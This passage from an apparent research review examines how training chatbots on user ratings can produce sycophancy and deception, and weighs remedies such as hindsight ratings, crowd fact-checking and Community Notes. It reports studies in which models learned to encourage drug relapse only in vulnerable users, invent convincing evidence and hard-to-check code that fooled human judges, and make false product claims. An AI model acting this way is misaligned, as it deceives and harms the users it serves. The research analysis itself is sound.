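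In another test, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, asked the chatbot for support. The researchers made 2% of these users gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and had them reward encouragement. The other 98% were independent and rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the groups apart from what users revealed about themselves. It encouraged the harmful behaviour in the first group and behaved properly with the second.

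Ratings favour a chatbot that adapts to each user. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users approve only of sound advice and the other 20 approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, one that encourages everyone gets 20, and one that adapts to each user gets all 1,000. The gain from exploiting the 20 is small, but the ratings don't penalise it.

Standard tests would have missed the change. Training often did not change the chatbot's scores on two sycophancy benchmarks, even when all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the scores were the same as before training. A company testing for this kind of damage therefore needs to look at the conversations it trained on and at separate groups of users, including small ones.

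Williams and colleagues used no real users and designed the feedback to reward bad behaviour. Their experiments therefore can't show how common such feedback is, and they concede that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. The booking test relies on the fewest assumptions, because nobody can rate a failure they can't see. The researchers also saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the results weren't limited to one model, though all of these models are small and old by current standards.

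### A disputed result with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to test whether training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

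For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes, which are user ratings. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests, chosen to imitate the quick checks people make.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more when they were right. They saw answers from before and after the model's training without knowing which was which. They approved more of the answers from after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose.

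| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges made at least as much effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more plausible invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test that the judges wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled the judges much less often.

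Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training setup behind these figures wasn't typical, which would weaken them as evidence against training on votes. They examined the code and found that the model being trained was given only the beginning of each story. They estimate that this left out information needed to answer the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model was given only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story, so it couldn't tell a true account of the story from an invented one.

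In these conditions, the model could rarely work out the right answer and was not rewarded for doing so. It could only improve how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models stuck to one option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

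They then corrected the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

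The researchers behind the original study replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because people who judge AI answers also have limited information and often can't read a whole source. Their critics point out that the paper doesn't mention these restrictions and presents the training as standard practice.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a long report she hasn't read is in much the same position as the reward model that wasn't given the story. But a chatbot would normally have the report, and a company could give it to the reward model too. The original figures therefore show what can happen when neither the model nor its rater has the evidence, and they probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary training.

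The repaired experiment is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues fixed only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with human judges. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively in the 28% of cases where it is wrong. The critics don't dispute the general danger of training on ratings. They write that optimising for user feedback has already led deployed products to mislead people, and one of them, Carroll, co-led the study with simulated users.

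The result after the fix is encouraging for a company that trains on votes, because a reward model that had learned from general human preferences helped raise accuracy once it was given the evidence. Part of the improvement may have come from the reward model's own ability to read the story rather than from anything it learned from voters. Even so, giving the reward model the relevant source is an easy precaution.

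### Preference training without human preferences

The most recent study, *Don't Blame The Preferences* by Yang and colleagues, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of small open models, whose developers had released copies from every stage. Each model first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training).

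The researchers used three tests of sycophancy. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, the second how often it shared the user's opinions, and the third how often it validated users or avoided challenging them when they asked for advice. The table gives the scores before and after preference training.

| Sycophancy score (%) | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
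|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sharing the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validating users seeking advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine comparisons, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The models were already highly sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of the sycophancy.

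Among the stages after supervised fine-tuning, the largest increase in these overall scores came from a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. OLMo 3 agreed with the user's opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this final stage. Rewarding correct answers to checkable questions evidently doesn't prevent a model from becoming more agreeable on other questions.

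The result depends partly on the measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* uses a different one and reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after preference training.

Neither finding is much evidence about user ratings, because in at least two of the three families no person chose the preferred answers. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), GPT-4o scored the candidate answers for Tülu 3, and the developers paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers' own paper, calls the data synthetic.

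About half of the 260,000 answer pairs in OLMo 3's preference data came from a rule described in *Olmo 3* (2025). For each prompt, a large model wrote the "preferred" answer and a much smaller model wrote the "rejected" one. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers. Training on the rule's pairs produced more sycophancy than training on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged, even though no human or model had compared the answers the rule had labeled.

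The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* claims more than the data can support, at least about human preferences. The study shows that preference training needn't make a model much more sycophantic when machines produced the labels, but it can't show what would have happened with thumbs ratings from users who wanted to hear that they were right.

Human preferences may also have influenced the models indirectly, because other AI models wrote much of the material for supervised fine-tuning, and those models had probably been through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. In a preliminary check, they found that a public dataset of human preferences activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy less strongly than either the fine-tuning data or the machine-made pairs did, but they didn't train a model on that dataset.

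Training on user ratings is risky when the model is already sycophantic. The covariance result in the previous section implies that a biased reward most affects behaviour that the model already shows some of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure in 60.5% of cases. If users' ratings gave the sycophantic answers the 0.5-point advantage from the Swiss example, training at $\beta = 1$ would raise that rate to about 72%. A company can find out whether its own ratings increase sycophancy by testing the model immediately before and after training on them, and comparing the result with a copy trained on everything except the ratings.

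## Collecting the rating after the outcome is known

The simulated travellers in the booking experiment rewarded a chatbot for flights it hadn't booked, because they rated it before they could find out. One remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees the results of the advice before judging it. To avoid exposing real people to the results of bad advice, the method uses a language model to simulate those results.

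### Foresight value and hindsight value

A customer wants an 8K television, but the shop has none. If the shop's chatbot tells her so, she leaves disappointed. If it says that the cheapest set is 8K, she buys it and gives the chatbot the highest rating, but the television that arrives a few days later is 4K.

The user's rating at the end of the chat reflects the *foresight value* of the conversation, which is how well she expects things to turn out given what she now believes. The *hindsight value* is how well they do turn out. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing her beliefs, for example by telling her that a television is 8K. Saying so doesn't change the television's resolution, so the chatbot can affect the hindsight value only through what she decides to do.

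Suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the false answer makes her 90% sure that the set is 8K, its foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0 for the honest answer. Its hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot gives the false answer in 10% of such conversations before training, the RLHF formula given earlier implies that training at $\beta = 4$ would raise that rate to 73% with foresight value as the reward, but lower it to about 0.2% with hindsight value.

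The rater also has to wait long enough. Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as a sum of the benefits $r_t$ at each later step, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives distant steps less weight:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t r_t$$

The sum leaves out everything after step $N$, which can change the total by at most $\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. If the steps are weeks, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the weekly benefit lies between 0 and 1, advice can be worth at most 10 in total. Up to 3.1 of that can come after step 10, but less than 0.05 can come after step 50. A few weeks would be long enough to rate advice about a television, but far too short for advice about a pension.

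### Training on simulated outcomes

In the experiments, the large language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer. It asked a shop's chatbot about three products whose features it couldn't see, decided whether to buy one, and said which of two shops had served it better. Under immediate feedback, it judged the shops on the conversations alone. Under *partial hindsight*, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of two small chatbots, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and trained them with either reinforcement learning or DPO.

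They then measured the customer's satisfaction and the "true utility" of the outcome, an objective score that is negative when a purchase leaves the customer worse off. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. After reinforcement learning, Llama 2 got mostly 5s on a five-point scale (a normalised average of 0.97), but its true utility was −0.71. With partial hindsight, its average rating was lower, at 0.41, but its true utility was +0.18.

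Immediate feedback did more damage with reinforcement learning than with DPO. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers and so has more chances to find ones that please the customer without helping.

The satisfaction scale reserved its top marks for accurate information and its lowest for misleading information, but this wording didn't prevent the problem because a customer who couldn't see the products couldn't tell which they had been given.

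*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined what the chatbots trained on immediate feedback claimed about the cheapest product in each scenario. The study varied whether that product had the feature the customer wanted.

| Chatbot says the product has the feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It does | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The chatbot has no information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
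| It doesn't | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to make this claim when the product had the feature as when it didn't. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so customers could learn very little from the claim. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had weakened the model's commitment to reporting its beliefs more than it had confused the model about the products.

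The published version of *RLHS* (2026) reports that training with hindsight brought similar improvements in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The researchers also tested the shopping chatbots on a version of TruthfulQA in which the model chooses between a true answer and a false one. Chatbots trained with hindsight chose the true answer more often than those trained on immediate feedback, for both models and both training methods.

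On TrustLLM, another collection of tests, Llama 3's average score for avoiding invented facts was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Its sycophancy rate rose from 68.5% to 70.0% with immediate feedback and fell to 66.7% with hindsight. The gains from hindsight were modest, but the training data covered only shopping.

### The test with human participants

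Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two trained versions of Llama 3 in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose what to ask the chatbot, which gave answers prepared in advance. Participants decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. These choices determined the regret rate.

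| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would not have shown that most buyers regretted trusting one chatbot while the other served buyers fairly well.

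Customers' first ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. This makes sense because an honest chatbot gives customers a realistic forecast, so their first ratings contain some information about the outcome.

However, the purchases were imaginary and the study took about five minutes, so participants gave the "later" rating almost immediately, and every buyer found out the truth. Real customers would have to wait for the television to arrive, notice the resolution and come back to complain.

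The training also relied on a simulated customer behaving like a real one. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. The agreement in all ten scenarios is encouraging, but it would happen about 3% of the time even if the simulated customer agreed with the majority in only 70% of scenarios overall.

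### Delayed ratings from real conversations

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected later ratings from people using chatbots in their own lives. For two weeks, eight participants used a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel, and to rate them again when a seemingly related email arrived. Of 182 conversations, 71 got both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

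Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32, and their accuracy rating in 23 cases, lowering it in 20. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers tested five such measures on eight people, so that result could easily be due to chance.

The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, and one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another raised his rating for accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. Both had come across better evidence without waiting for advice to succeed or fail, and a later rating can also capture such evidence.

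Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't check the answers, so they can't say whether the second ratings were more accurate than the first. Some of the change may be hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was obvious all along. Being asked repeatedly also made one participant warier of the chatbot's praise, so the survey itself may have lowered some ratings. To time its questions, the extension had to read people's email and keep a record of their browsing on their own computers. Many users would refuse to give a chatbot company that access.

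A shorter delay avoids this intrusion. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as hindsight. The method shows the model that message, such as a complaint that it ignored a request for a yes-or-no answer, and recalculates how likely the model would be to write each word of its original answer. It then penalizes the words that have become less likely. This should work well when a programmer pastes in an error message, but it can't correct a mistake that the user hasn't noticed before sending the next message.

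*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) applies the hindsight idea to assistants that act on a user's behalf. The user corrects the assistant after seeing what it did, and the assistant stores the correction. For example, she might tell it that she now prefers Sprite after it brings her a Coke. This is much easier than teaching a model facts, because she is the authority on which drink she likes.

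### How far to trust a simulated outcome

A simulator can be wrong about what would have happened. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate them.

The reply holds only if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. If the prompt includes "this television is 8K", the simulator may simulate an 8K picture, and the false claim is still rewarded.

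That precaution protects against persuasion, but the simulator may still overrate particular actions, and the chatbot's advice influences which actions people take. Suppose the simulator wrongly believes that a certain additive cures oil leaks. A chatbot that recommends the additive will score well however it words the recommendation, and training will teach it to recommend the additive more often. If the chatbot and the simulator learned the same myth from the same web pages, nothing in the training will expose it.

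The television shop is an easy case to simulate because a product list shows which sets are 8K. A developer who has the list could also check the chatbot's claims against it directly, but simulating the outcome is still useful because it shows which false claims lead to bad purchases. If the developer doesn't know the answer to a question, the simulated outcome is only a guess.

### What the outcome doesn't reveal

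Users can miss a chatbot's errors even after seeing a real outcome, because they see only what followed from the choice they made. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and got her adjustable racks, so she had no reason to suspect that she had overpaid by $180. A rater who saw the full details of every product would catch the error, but shoppers rarely have that information.

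False warnings are even harder to detect. If the chatbot wrongly says that a shop has no 8K televisions, the customer goes home and never finds out. Likewise, people in the human study who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. Delayed ratings therefore penalise false promises more reliably than false warnings. A chatbot trained on them could become too discouraging, much as the booking assistant learned to talk people out of travelling.

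Outcomes also have causes other than the advice. Suppose correct instructions stop a dripping tap 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. If we use likelihood ratios, as in the section on checked samples, a fixed tap multiplies the odds that the advice was right by 4, and a tap that still drips divides them by 4. Either result is far more informative than the thumbs-up in the earlier example, which multiplied the odds by 1.125. But if 95% of people given good advice about a cold recover within two weeks, and 94% of people given bad advice do, recovery multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

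Few users would come back to report even a clear outcome. Someone who fixed a dripping tap with a chatbot's advice has little reason to reopen the chat, and if the repair failed, they may have switched to another chatbot. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but users can stay satisfied with a wrong answer for years if they never discover the error.

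| Question | What the user finds out | Value of a delayed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Code to run | Within minutes, whether it works | High, except for hidden bugs and security flaws |
| A booking | Within days, whether it exists | High |
| A household repair | Within hours or weeks, whether it held | High if the fault wouldn't have cleared by itself |
| A product to buy | On delivery, whether it meets the need | Good for false claims about that product, poor for better options left out |
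| A cold remedy | Whether she recovered, as most people do | Very low |
| Pension advice | Decades later, after many other influences | Very low |
| The date Swiss women got the vote | Usually nothing | None, unless someone corrects her |

This method works best for tasks where the company can see the result itself, such as code that runs inside its own tool, because it doesn't need the user to come back. For bookings and repairs, the company could send the user one short question when the result is due. Before training on the replies, it should compare them with a sample of cases whose outcomes have been checked, since users may blame the chatbot for an airline's cancellation or credit it with a repair that a neighbour finished.

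## Asking about accuracy and pooling many raters

If waiting won't show whether an answer is accurate, a company can ask users a more precise question about it, or ask many people to rate the same answer and combine their ratings.

### Changing the question

A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user found an answer accurate, useful or pleasant. Asking "Is this accurate?" instead of "Was this helpful?" should help, since experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues showed that people can make such judgments separately.

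But people can't rate accuracy reliably when they don't know the right answer. When Warren and colleagues asked directly about accuracy, wrong answers still scored almost as high as right ones. *Self-certification* found a similar limit on social media, where asking people to certify that posts were accurate seemed to work only when fact-checks also told them which posts were likely to be false.

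People can also interpret "accurate" in different ways. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) asked Twitter users whether a potentially misleading tweet was accurate and whether they agreed with a summary of its main claim. The two answers had a correlation of only 0.45, and only 0.29 among people who also saw a correction. The correction made people less likely to agree with the claim but had no clear effect on their ratings of the tweet's accuracy. The researchers suspect that some people accept that a claim is false but still call the tweet accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth.

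That is a reason to let users mark the sentence they doubt. An answer about Swiss suffrage might contain ten true sentences and one wrong date, and a single rating can't show where the error is. Marking the sentence would also save checkers time. The evidence from tweets supports this design only indirectly, because the researchers picked out the claim themselves. A sentence that nobody marks may still be false.

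An "I can't tell" button could remove some of the guesses. In the hypothetical vote on the Swiss question, the wrong answer won by 56 to 44. If half of the people guessing each answer, 35 of the 70 who didn't know the date, had pressed the button instead, the right answer would have won by 37 to 28. The button wouldn't stop a user who is sure that the date is 1959 from voting for it. Wojcik and colleagues and the study of news headlines described next both included a "don't know" option, but neither tested how much it improved the results.

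### Lay crowds and fact-checkers

Even when individual ratings are poor, their average can be good. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested this on 207 news articles from Facebook, many of which Facebook's systems had flagged as possibly misleading. Three professional fact-checkers read and researched every article. The 1,128 American laypeople, recruited online, each saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 randomly chosen articles and spent about 36 seconds on each. Half of the laypeople also saw the publisher's web domain.

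Everyone rated the articles on seven scales, including how true, reliable and unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged the seven scores. They then drew simulated crowds of 2 to 26 laypeople, half Democrats and half Republicans, and compared each crowd's average rating with the three fact-checkers' average.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One fact-checker with another | 0.62 |
| 12 laypeople, publisher hidden, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.57 |
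| 8 laypeople, publisher shown, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.58 |
| 22 laypeople, publisher shown, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.66 |

The comparison makes the crowds look somewhat better than they are, because the average of three experts' ratings is less erratic than one expert's ratings. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another, her ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. By that standard, 22 laypeople do almost as well as one expert.

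The researchers also tested whether crowds could tell true articles from the rest. Given one of each, a crowd of 26 people who knew the publisher rated the true article higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% when the fact-checkers were unanimous and below 80% when they disagreed. Ten lay ratings of an article cost about 90 cents in total.

The experiment had several advantages over ratings in a private chat. About 100 people rated each article, and they answered direct questions about accuracy. They hadn't asked for the articles and had little to gain from calling them true. The researchers assigned the articles at random, so nobody could choose the ones they loved or hated. Balancing the parties also helped Democratic and Republican biases cancel out.

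In a private chat, only one person sees the answer. She decides whether to rate it, usually rates her general satisfaction, and may have a belief or plan that depends on the answer. The company can't balance her rating against one from someone with the opposite bias, and for a question about Swiss history it may not know what the opposite bias would be. Headlines also contain clues to their accuracy, such as sensational wording or a disreputable publisher, whereas a chatbot can state a wrong date in the same tone as a right one.

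A company could recreate some of these conditions by removing personal details from a sample of answers and paying 20 strangers to judge each one. The strangers would have no belief of their own to defend, but they would be annotators rather than users, and their ratings would cost more than user ratings.

### Estimating who is reliable

A plain average gives every rater the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's reliability without an answer key, and applied it to patients' recorded answers. The method requires several raters to judge many of the same items. *DAiSEE* (2016), a project that labelled video clips, describes the steps. The method starts with a provisional verdict on each item and estimates how often each rater departs from these verdicts. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates, and repeats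 both steps until the error rates stop changing much.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge whether each of several thousand answers is right. Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of them and with Cleo on 58%, while Ben and Cleo agree on 52%. Assume that their mistakes are independent and that each of them is as good at recognising right answers as wrong ones. If all three do better than chance, Ana must be accurate 90% of the time and Ben and Cleo 60% each. With these accuracies, Ana and Ben are both correct on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of answers and both mistaken on 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, so they agree on 58%.

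With these estimates, one good rater can outweigh two poor ones. Suppose Ben and Cleo call an answer right and Ana calls it wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance of these ratings is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4%. If it is right, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%. If half of all answers are right, the odds are 4 to 1 that Ana is correct.

The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. Suppose that Ben and Cleo read the same unreliable websites. Each is still correct 60% of the time and still agrees with Ana on 58% of answers, but they agree with each other on 90%. The same calculation now puts Ben and Cleo at 95% accuracy and Ana at 59%, because it counts their shared errors as evidence of accuracy. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity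 contest for labels". Ana is still correct 90% of the time, but her answers can no longer outweigh theirs.

Chat logs rarely meet even the first requirement, since Ana, Ben and Cleo would almost never rate the same answer.

### Approval across viewpoints

Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), deals with errors shared by people on the same political side. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

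Wojcik and colleagues developed the algorithm when the feature was called Birdwatch. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant for all ratings, and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's is $f_n$, so their product raises the prediction when the viewpoints match and lowers it when they conflict. The note's intercept, $i_n$, is the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the viewpoints it finds closely follow political ideology.

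The algorithm chooses the numbers that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for the intercepts as for the viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40.

Suppose 100 people of average leniency ($i_u = 0$) rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint of −1, 20 have a viewpoint of +1, and $\mu$ is 0.2.

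| | Approvals from the 80 | Approvals from the 20 | Total | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 76 (95%) | 2 (10%) | 78 | 0.325 |
| Cross-viewpoint note | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 | 0.500 |

Ignoring the small effect of the penalty, the partisan note has a viewpoint of −0.425. The formula then predicts 0.2 + 0.325 + 0.425 = 0.95 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.325 − 0.425 = 0.10 for the smaller one, which matches their ratings. The other note has a viewpoint of 0, so the prediction for both groups is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70. X would show this note and not the partisan one, even though the partisan one has more approvals. In this example, the intercept depends on the average of the two groups' approval rates, so the larger group doesn't count for more than the smaller one.

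After a first round of scoring, the 2022 algorithm removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, then scored the notes again. This rule and a similar one for people who write notes removed roughly half of all raters. Such filtering removes careless and malicious raters, but it could also exclude an expert who often sees errors that others miss.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw notes it selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes that had simply won at least 84% of the votes, the reduction was 22%. The 41% figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose between algorithms. In a later survey of the chosen algorithm, the reduction was 26%.

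### Accuracy, coverage and delay

Few studies of Community Notes check whether the notes are accurate. The best-known one, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, examined 205 randomly sampled notes on posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). This is strong evidence that notes about vaccines are accurate, but vaccines are a subject with plenty of authoritative sources to cite, and the result may not apply to breaking news or obscure history.

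Most Community Notes never appear in public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) analysed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them and later withdrew 30.2% of the displayed notes as ratings changed. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found a similar display rate of 11.5% among 1.8 million notes. The chances of display vary by subject. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that notes about scams easily win approval across viewpoints because people on both sides recognise fraud as harmful.

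Many posts that people doubt get no note. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 29,294 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify in early 2026. Volunteers had written notes on 15.6% of them, and X displayed a note on 3.3%. Not all the others needed correcting, since Grok judged about half of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict. But X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so readers can't distinguish a post that volunteers found accurate from one that nobody examined. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, also found that notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it studied about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

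Agreement also takes time. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, and that longer delays made agreement less likely. In a sample of about 30,000 health notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. These delays would matter less to a company collecting training data than to someone reading a false post, but low coverage matters to both, especially if the notes that raters agree on are mostly about easy subjects.

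### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but people still do all the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, the Community Writer, which X's own team built. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes. The number of notes X displayed per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in the first year.

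The Community Writer is a deployed example of a model optimised against pooled ratings. One of its two writing models, a version of Grok, had extra training based on which notes people had found helpful. For each post, each writing model drafts up to three notes, and the system keeps the draft that scores highest with another model trained on past ratings, which is best-of-N selection with a small N. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and the system deletes a published proposal if its first few ratings are bad.

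Miller and colleagues measure success by approval, speed and views, not by the accuracy of the notes. Unlike ordinary RLHF, their system requires people to approve each note before the public sees it. This is a safeguard, but those people may have the same weaknesses as the earlier raters whose judgments trained the system. If a confident tone or a link to a familiar website impresses raters on both political sides, the training will favour these features, and the new raters will probably like them too.

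Li and Bakker tested their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026, comparing 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. These ratings also measure approval, and nobody in the experiment checked them against an independent standard of accuracy.

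AI has increased the supply of notes much faster than the supply of ratings. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that proposed notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%. A note needs about ten ratings to qualify for display, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. A chatbot company would have a much worse shortage of ratings, because its model writes a new answer for almost every question.

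### Errors that both sides share

Approval across viewpoints is a test of broad appeal. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends this method but concedes that it is "not obviously the right approach to correcting misinformation". It mainly argues that a correction has to persuade the people who believe the false claim, so their approval is a good sign that it will work. This is a sound reason to use the method to choose public corrections, but a weaker reason to use it to decide what is true.

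The method can reject a true note. Even if the partisan note in the worked example corrects a myth that the smaller group believes, its intercept is still 0.325 and X still hides it. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to avoid accurate statements that one side dislikes.

It can also accept a false one. Suppose a note gives 1959 as the year Swiss women got the vote, and 80% of raters on each side find it helpful. Approval doesn't vary with viewpoint, so with $\mu$ at 0.2 the note's intercept is 0.6, well above the threshold. Most people's ignorance of Swiss history has nothing to do with their politics, so balancing the raters doesn't help. Correcting the error would require information the ratings don't contain, such as a checked answer or the raters' predictions of how other people will respond.

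## Rewarding raters for honest reports without an answer key

Pooled ratings are most useful when people look closely at an answer and report what they think. Chatbot users have little reason to do either, because careful reading takes time and they can press thumbs-up without it. Paying them a fixed fee per rating would reward them for rating quickly. Wen and colleagues paid their judges more for being right, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew the correct answers.

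*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that need no answer key because they score each person's rating by its statistical relation to other people's ratings. The goal is a rule that is *incentive compatible*, meaning that honest reporting is each rater's best choice under stated assumptions. An honest rating can still be wrong. A user who mistakenly believes that Swiss women got the vote in 1959 is being honest when she approves of an answer that gives that date.

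### Scoring a forecast when the truth comes out later

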